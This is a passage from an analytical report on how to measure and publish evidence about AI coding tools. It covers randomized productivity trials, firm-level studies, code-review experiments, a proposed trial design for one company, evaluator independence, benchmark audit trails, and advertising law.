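The developers had defined the tasks in advance, which also mattered. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, so a study that measured productivity in lines of code might have reported a large gain from a tool that slowed people down.

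The developers misjudged the effect even after experiencing it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. Some said this was easier, which may have made the work seem faster than it was.

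Surveys of AI users should therefore carry little weight as evidence of speed. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that increase.

The 19% slowdown applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the developers knew their code well and the projects were large and relied on unwritten knowledge. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A developer starting a small project might well have been faster with the same tools. The models are now nearly two years old, so the trial is poor evidence about current agents. It's still a good reason to time the work instead of relying on engineers' own estimates of their speed.

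### Why the follow-up failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 codebases. METR (2026) reported these results in February, shown here with those of the first trial:

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
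| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR confusingly described the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%". The original group's estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, says that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged", presumably from misreading a negative speedup as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the follow-up as showing an 18% productivity boost. Those posts got the direction right but overstated the evidence, since both of the new intervals include zero and METR called the data unreliable.

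The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few missing tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she keeps the tenth out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

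Other problems arose after the coin flip. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who used agents had trouble reporting their time because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Some developers' work differed in quality between the two conditions, with more tests or documentation in one, so the times weren't for quite the same work.

METR concluded that developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. This trial design becomes less reliable as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out.

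### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, a trial can compare two AI tools. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing people with the current model and then with its successor. METR ran a similar trial in November 2026, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further).

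People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, and participants could not hold back tasks. Counting only active time also avoided the problem of people doing other work while an agent ran.

But the pilot had just one task, which was unusually convenient because a program's running time is easy to measure. The 1.8 figure may not apply to vague feature requests. Fixed tasks can also make AI look better than it is if they're too simple. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data.

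*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared similar models on developers' own work. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

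The timing was a strength, because the users hadn't chosen when to lose the model. But the merge rate was a poor outcome measure. Before Fable's release, these developers were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the developer who wrote the pull request had also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge mostly shows that developers were satisfied with their own work. Hua also estimated that developers who switched to newer models got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

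Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, this result and METR's could both be right, because a better model could help a lot with a hard optimisation problem but hardly at all with routine changes. A buyer with mostly routine work should try the cheaper model first.

### From more code to finished work

The largest of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), compares firms that adopted AI at different times. It uses records of code, project tasks and calendars from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work.

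Chen and Stratton use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts an agent in March and another in September. By August, the first firm's weekly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 and the second's from 100 to 108. The second firm's increase of 8 is an estimate of how much the first firm's output would have risen without the agent, so the estimated effect is 22 pull requests a week. The method assumes that, without the agent, output at both firms would have changed by similar amounts. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend partly on how long legal and security checks take, which is plausible. But a firm might also buy an agent just as it starts a big project, and its output would then have risen anyway.

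After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Yet the number of project tasks they resolved didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long they would take. Much of the gain seems to have been lost during code review, as reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

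This is evidence that agents weren't writing code like senior engineers, whose code should need fewer revisions. It isn't conclusive, because reviewers may have been more suspicious of AI code, and the data predate the current models. An increase of up to 12% would still be worth a lot to most firms.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the gains from AI similarly shrink between writing code and releasing it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human work, which means AI is a poor substitute for the human steps.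 Doubling the amount of code therefore achieves little if the same people still have to review and release it. In Anthropic's trial, the social scientists with Claude Code started 14% more projects but hadn't submitted or posted more papers after six months, though papers can take longer than that.

Quality may suffer as well. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data from 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. There was no randomised comparison, so other changes at the companies may explain some of the growth.

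An increase in output can overstate how much faster people do their old work. Anthropic reports that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did without AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa discusses this figure and concludes, from common economic assumptions, that coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. That would be a large gain, but it could be far below eightfold. People also take on different tasks when AI makes them quick to do. If an agent builds a dashboard in ten minutes, it saves an engineer two days of work only if she would otherwise have spent two days building it. METR therefore distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in the value of the work.

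### Field experiments on code review

There is less experimental evidence on AI in code review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024. The tool, which used GPT-4o at the time, suggested code changes to address human reviewers' comments rather than looking for faults itself.

In the first trial, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the tool was on, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. The reviewers were checking the AI's suggestions, which were meant for the authors. Meta withdrew the tool and changed the display so that authors saw the suggestions but reviewers had to open them. In a second trial, changes spent 0.4% longer in review with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

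A benchmark could not have revealed this problem, because it came from where the suggestions appeared on the screen. Benchmark scores also poorly predicted how often code authors would use the suggestions. A later model exactly reproduced the engineers' own fixes in 68% of cases on Meta's benchmark, but code authors applied its suggestions for only about 20% of the comments that called for a code change. Some may have fixed the code themselves in a different way.

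Meta's trials measured time and accepted suggestions, but not how many bugs got through, so a tool that made reviewers faster by making them careless would have passed. Smaller experiments have examined how people work with AI reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a study at the car software company WirelessCar. Each participant reviewed the same two pull requests, using the AI assistant in a different way for each. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), each participant judged nine pull requests, with random assignment to three kinds of AI review. Such studies can help a vendor design its product, but reviewers may trust a tool and still miss faults. In the planted-bug experiment described earlier, developers who started from an AI review found no more bugs than those who started without one.

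### A trial for Larkfield

*Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) adapts METR's first design for ordinary companies. Engineers estimate how long each task will take before it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The company then compares each engineer's ratio of actual to estimated time with and without AI, so a habit of underestimating doesn't skew the comparison. If an engineer's tasks take three times her estimates without AI and 1.5 times with it, AI has halved her time. Shore also recommends mixing the two kinds of task over the same weeks, because companies often improve how they plan work when they introduce AI, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the gains from better planning to AI.

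Larkfield's engineers already use a cheap coding assistant and won't give it up. The company therefore compares the new agent with the tools it already has, or in Shore's words "a lot of expensive AI" with "a sprinkling of cheap AI". This doesn't show how much AI helps overall, but it does show what Larkfield would gain by buying the agent. The trial works like this:

1. All 40 engineers practise with the agent for two weeks. The trial then runs for three months, which at Larkfield's usual rate gives about 900 tasks.

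2. The tasks come from the company's normal queue, so engineers can't choose which ones to submit. Each engineer writes an estimate, and a program then assigns the task to the new agent or the existing tools. An engineer who can't face a task without the agent may exempt it before the draw. Larkfield counts the exemptions and reports them with the result, because they are probably the tasks on which the agent helps most.

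3. The main outcome is the number of hours that people actively spend on each task until it's merged. This includes the reviewers' hours, which METR's first trial left out. Time spent waiting for the agent doesn't count if the engineer is doing something else. Larkfield also records how many days each task takes to reach customers.

4. Every task stays in the group that the program chose, even if the engineer breaks the rule. Unfinished tasks also stay in the results. Otherwise, engineers could make the existing tools look faster by abandoning the hardest tasks that they had to do with them.

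5. Larkfield follows every merged change for six months. Someone who doesn't know which tools the author used traces each serious fault to the change that caused it, and adds the repair time to that task. If 4.5% of changes need a later fix, as in the study of open-source projects described earlier, 450 tasks in each group are about enough to detect a doubling of that rate, but far too few to detect a rise of half.

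6. Before the trial, Larkfield decides that it will buy the agent only if the whole confidence interval shows a saving of more than 5% of people's time. If its tasks vary as much as METR's did, the interval will extend about ten points either side of the estimate, so the measured saving would have to be about 15%. It reviews the decision when the six months of fault records are complete.

The trial could still miss a slowdown that affects all the tasks, so Larkfield tracks how long changes wait for review before and during the trial. If the wait grows a lot, the company can give the agent to its teams one at a time, in random order, and see whether the teams that have it also finish more work. The estimate would be rough with so few teams, but the company would probably notice if the queue doubled.

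Some engineers might still refuse to use the existing tools instead of the agent for half their tasks. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Larkfield could run a two-day session using some of the 20 tasks it set aside for testing the agent's next version, and keep the rest for that test. Each engineer would do some tasks with the agent and others with the existing tools.

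The AI code reviewer needs a different trial, which is easier to run because nobody has to give anything up. The tool reviews every pull request, but a program randomly hides its comments on half of them until a human reviewer has approved the change. Larkfield compares the two groups by reviewers' hours and the number of serious faults still in the code at approval. Before release, an engineer reads the hidden comments and fixes any real faults they describe, so that the experiment doesn't harm patients. Each of these is a fault the tool caught and the human reviewer missed. Larkfield also counts faults found in either group over the next six months, because both the reviewer and the tool may have missed them.

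## Who runs the test and what they must publish

Larkfield ran its own tests, but many buyers can't afford to and have to rely on published results. They need to know who was involved in a test and what each person or company could gain. They can't learn this from the word "independent", which Greptile, for example, used for a test that it had run and scored itself.

### The parts of independence

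A buyer can ask six separate questions about any test:

| Question | How the answer can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | A testing company that wants more work from a sponsor knows which result the sponsor would prefer. |
| Who chose the tasks? | A vendor whose product enforces coding rules may count rule violations as bugs, as Qodo did. |
| Who configured the tools? | Qodo moved up Martian's ranking after a rerun with corrected settings. |
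| Who scored the output? | Greptile's grader accepted comments that Tenki's judges apparently rejected. |
| Who could stop or edit publication? | If a vendor can shelve bad results, readers see only the good ones. |
| Who sells something? | A seller gains from a high score for its own product and a low score for a rival's. |

Buyers also have a stake in the result. Larkfield's graders might lose part of their work to the tool, and a manager who has already asked for the budget may want it to do well. Hiding who wrote each comment reduces both problems.

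### A commissioned study

Vendors know their own benchmarks aren't very convincing. Nakatsugawa (2026) wrote in *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a March post on CodeRabbit's blog, that vendors' tools always come first on their makers' tests. One solution is to pay an outside firm to run the test.

The same month, the research firm Signal65 published *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026), which compares CodeRabbit, Cursor BugBot, GitHub Copilot, Greptile and Qodo Merge on pull requests that had introduced bugs into six open-source repositories. CodeRabbit came first, with 95.88% precision.

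The study's web page ends with "Research commissioned by:", but the text doesn't name the sponsor. We can infer that it was probably CodeRabbit, since Signal65 also produced an infographic with a section headed "Why CodeRabbit". A commissioned study should name its sponsor in words beside the main result.

A buyer should find out who paid for a test and whether that sponsor chose the repositories, advised on the settings or could have kept the results from being published. Somebody has to pay for testing, and payment alone doesn't make the figures wrong.

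The 95.88% figure is also less precise than it looks. The smallest sample that could produce it is 97 comments, 93 of them correct, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. The infographic lists 25 critical bugs for CodeRabbit and 22, 18, 9 and 8 for the other tools. CodeRabbit's three-bug lead over the runner-up could easily be luck, though its lead over the last two tools probably isn't.

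### METR's terms at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is a useful example because METR disclosed so much about its terms, although it didn't test whether a coding tool performs like a senior engineer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for using its models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

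METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR had worked under different terms earlier that autumn. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

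| Published | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
| 5 November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic made no redactions when it had a veto, but made many when it had only the right to redact. A published result should therefore state what control the company had over publication and how it used that control.

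A company can also influence a report by limiting what the evaluator examines. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it, so testers should list the tests they planned but didn't carry out.

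A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December because the information could help other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the evidence, though the public still couldn't.

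Evaluators' non-financial ties to a company matter too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. But SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR isn't independent, citing its staff's social ties to AI companies, its shared offices and Anthropic's power to end its access. METR had disclosed the social ties and the offices itself. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work.

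These ties are a good reason for a second evaluator, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR read the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

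### Permission to publish

A customer with no ties to a vendor may still have agreed not to publish test results. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, reports that Fireworks AI, which hosts language models, prohibits competitive benchmarking. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* reports that the terms of Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, ban publishing benchmark results.

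Unlike those companies, Cognition is known for coding agents. Its *Enterprise Terms of Service* let customers use its services "for your internal business purposes only". That phrase doesn't mention benchmarks, but a cautious lawyer might doubt that a public comparison counts as an internal purpose.

Such restrictions may not hold up in court. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether AI companies' terms of use are as enforceable as they look, though they discuss other bans, such as those on building competing models and spreading disinformation. Few buyers will want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Larkfield should get written permission to publish before the test starts, when the vendor doesn't yet know whether the result will be favorable.

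### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Knowing who ran a test doesn't show whether its tasks were sound. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. This record would accompany the score wherever it appeared, and would contain:

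- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- details that the hidden tests require but the request leaves out, such as the name of a function
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks of the answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fell short of this, because OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts and a model's result on each task, anyone could have calculated the model's exact pass rate on the sound tasks rather than a wide range.

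An audit trail would be a big improvement, but it mostly describes the benchmark rather than how someone ran it, so it wouldn't show that a tester had configured a rival's product badly. The audit's findings also depend on the auditor, since OpenAI's AI-assisted and human reviews of SWE-Bench Pro found different numbers of broken tasks. So the trail should also identify the auditor, who ran each tool, and the settings they used.

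### Benchmarks that only their owners can see

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, and that GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and it gave no scores for other companies' models. Cursor prominently featured scores on its own CursorBench when it launched Composer 2.5. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor on an internal coding evaluation.

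OpenAI could help readers interpret its 4.6-point gain on Expert-SWE just by publishing the number of tasks, which wouldn't reveal the tasks themselves. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 8 points worse to 17 points better with 100 tasks, and from about 1 to 9 points better with 1,000.

Keeping the tasks private protects against contamination, but it doesn't stop a company from tuning its own product to tasks that its staff can read. The protection also weakens whenever someone tests another company's model, because that company may log the requests it receives. There are three ways to let outsiders check a benchmark while protecting most of the answers.

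A trusted third-party auditor can inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Software can do some of this work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that examines tasks one by one for hidden dependencies, gaps in the instructions and weak grading. The agreement should guarantee that the auditor can publish the number of tasks, the share that are broken and the scores on the rest. Otherwise the company could redact the figures that readers need.

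Delayed release means keeping the tasks secret while the benchmark is in use and publishing them when it is retired. The company can first publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that the released tasks are the ones the company used. *Position* (2025) recommends competitions in which independent teams attempt new tasks during the same limited period. The organisers could publish the tasks as soon as the competition ended.

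The company can also publish a sample, if an outsider draws it at random. If outsiders inspect 30 of 300 tasks and find nothing wrong, as many as about 11% of all the tasks could still be broken, but 30% is very unlikely. The sample can also reveal contamination later. If a new model scores 90% on the published tasks and 60% on the private ones, its training data probably included the published answers.

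### When an advertised claim needs evidence

Advertisers may be legally required to have evidence for their claims, though publishing it is mostly voluntary. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission) enforces the US ban on deceptive advertising. Under its long-standing policy, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser who says that tests prove a claim must have those tests.

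The FTC applied this principle in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025), the FTC said independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado had sold the detector for general use, although its model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing.

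The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC's commissioners approved 3–0. Workado can no longer make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* treats it as a reminder that ordinary advertising principles apply to AI products. Another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standard of evidence for such claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

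A vendor of coding tools could easily make a similar mistake by measuring a 90% catch rate on small fixes to open-source Python projects and then advertising that its tool "catches 90% of your bugs". That claim covers a much wider range of code than the vendor tested.

"Senior-level" is harder to classify. US law gives advertisers more freedom with puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that buyers wouldn't take literally. "Codex is now a senior engineer", followed by a joke about paperwork, is probably puffery, and so is a claim that reviews "feel like" a senior engineer's. "Catches as many serious faults as senior engineers do" is measurable, so it needs evidence.

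"Performs at a senior level" could be praise or a factual claim, depending on what surrounds it. On its own, it may be mere praise, because companies don't agree on what "senior" means. If it appears beside a chart of bug-catching scores, a buyer could reasonably take it to mean that the vendor had tested its tool against senior engineers. The FTC considers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, so a vendor should make that comparison before using the phrase this way.

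The law therefore makes vague claims safer for vendors than precise ones. Larkfield can correct for this by putting its rewritten claim into the contract, along with a right to a refund if the tool fails the agreed test.

### A disclosure list

Vendors, researchers and buyers can all use the list below when they publish a result. The right-hand column shows how Larkfield might complete it for the AI code reviewer.

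| What to disclose | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and margin, with the date they were set | Catches at most ten percentage points fewer serious faults than senior engineers, with at most one more wrong comment per pull request; set before the first review |
| Money and free use | Larkfield paid for its engineers' time, and the vendor provided a free trial |
| Other ties | Nobody involved owns shares in the vendor; the graders work with the engineers they graded |
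| Choice of tasks | Larkfield chose 200 pull requests with a known serious fault and 200 ordinary ones |
| Audit of tasks | Two engineers decided which faults were serious before seeing any of the tool's comments |
| Protection against leaks | Private code, with the later history removed |
| Versions and settings | Version 4.2 with default settings, which the vendor checked before the test |
| Human and simple baselines | Eight senior and eight junior engineers, with up to 30 minutes per review and no AI; a plain prompt |
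| Scoring | An LLM judge matched comments to faults, and people checked its verdicts on the tool and the seniors; two engineers graded a sample of the comments without knowing who wrote them |
| Results | All counts and confidence intervals, including critical faults missed and the three reviews that produced no result; verdict undecided |
| Changes to the plan | Larkfield first checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, then decided to check the rest |
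| Tests planned but not done | None |
| Control over publication | The vendor could comment on the draft, but couldn't edit or stop it; its reply appears in full |
| What is missing, and why | The code is confidential; an outside engineer rescored 40 random pull requests under a confidentiality agreement |
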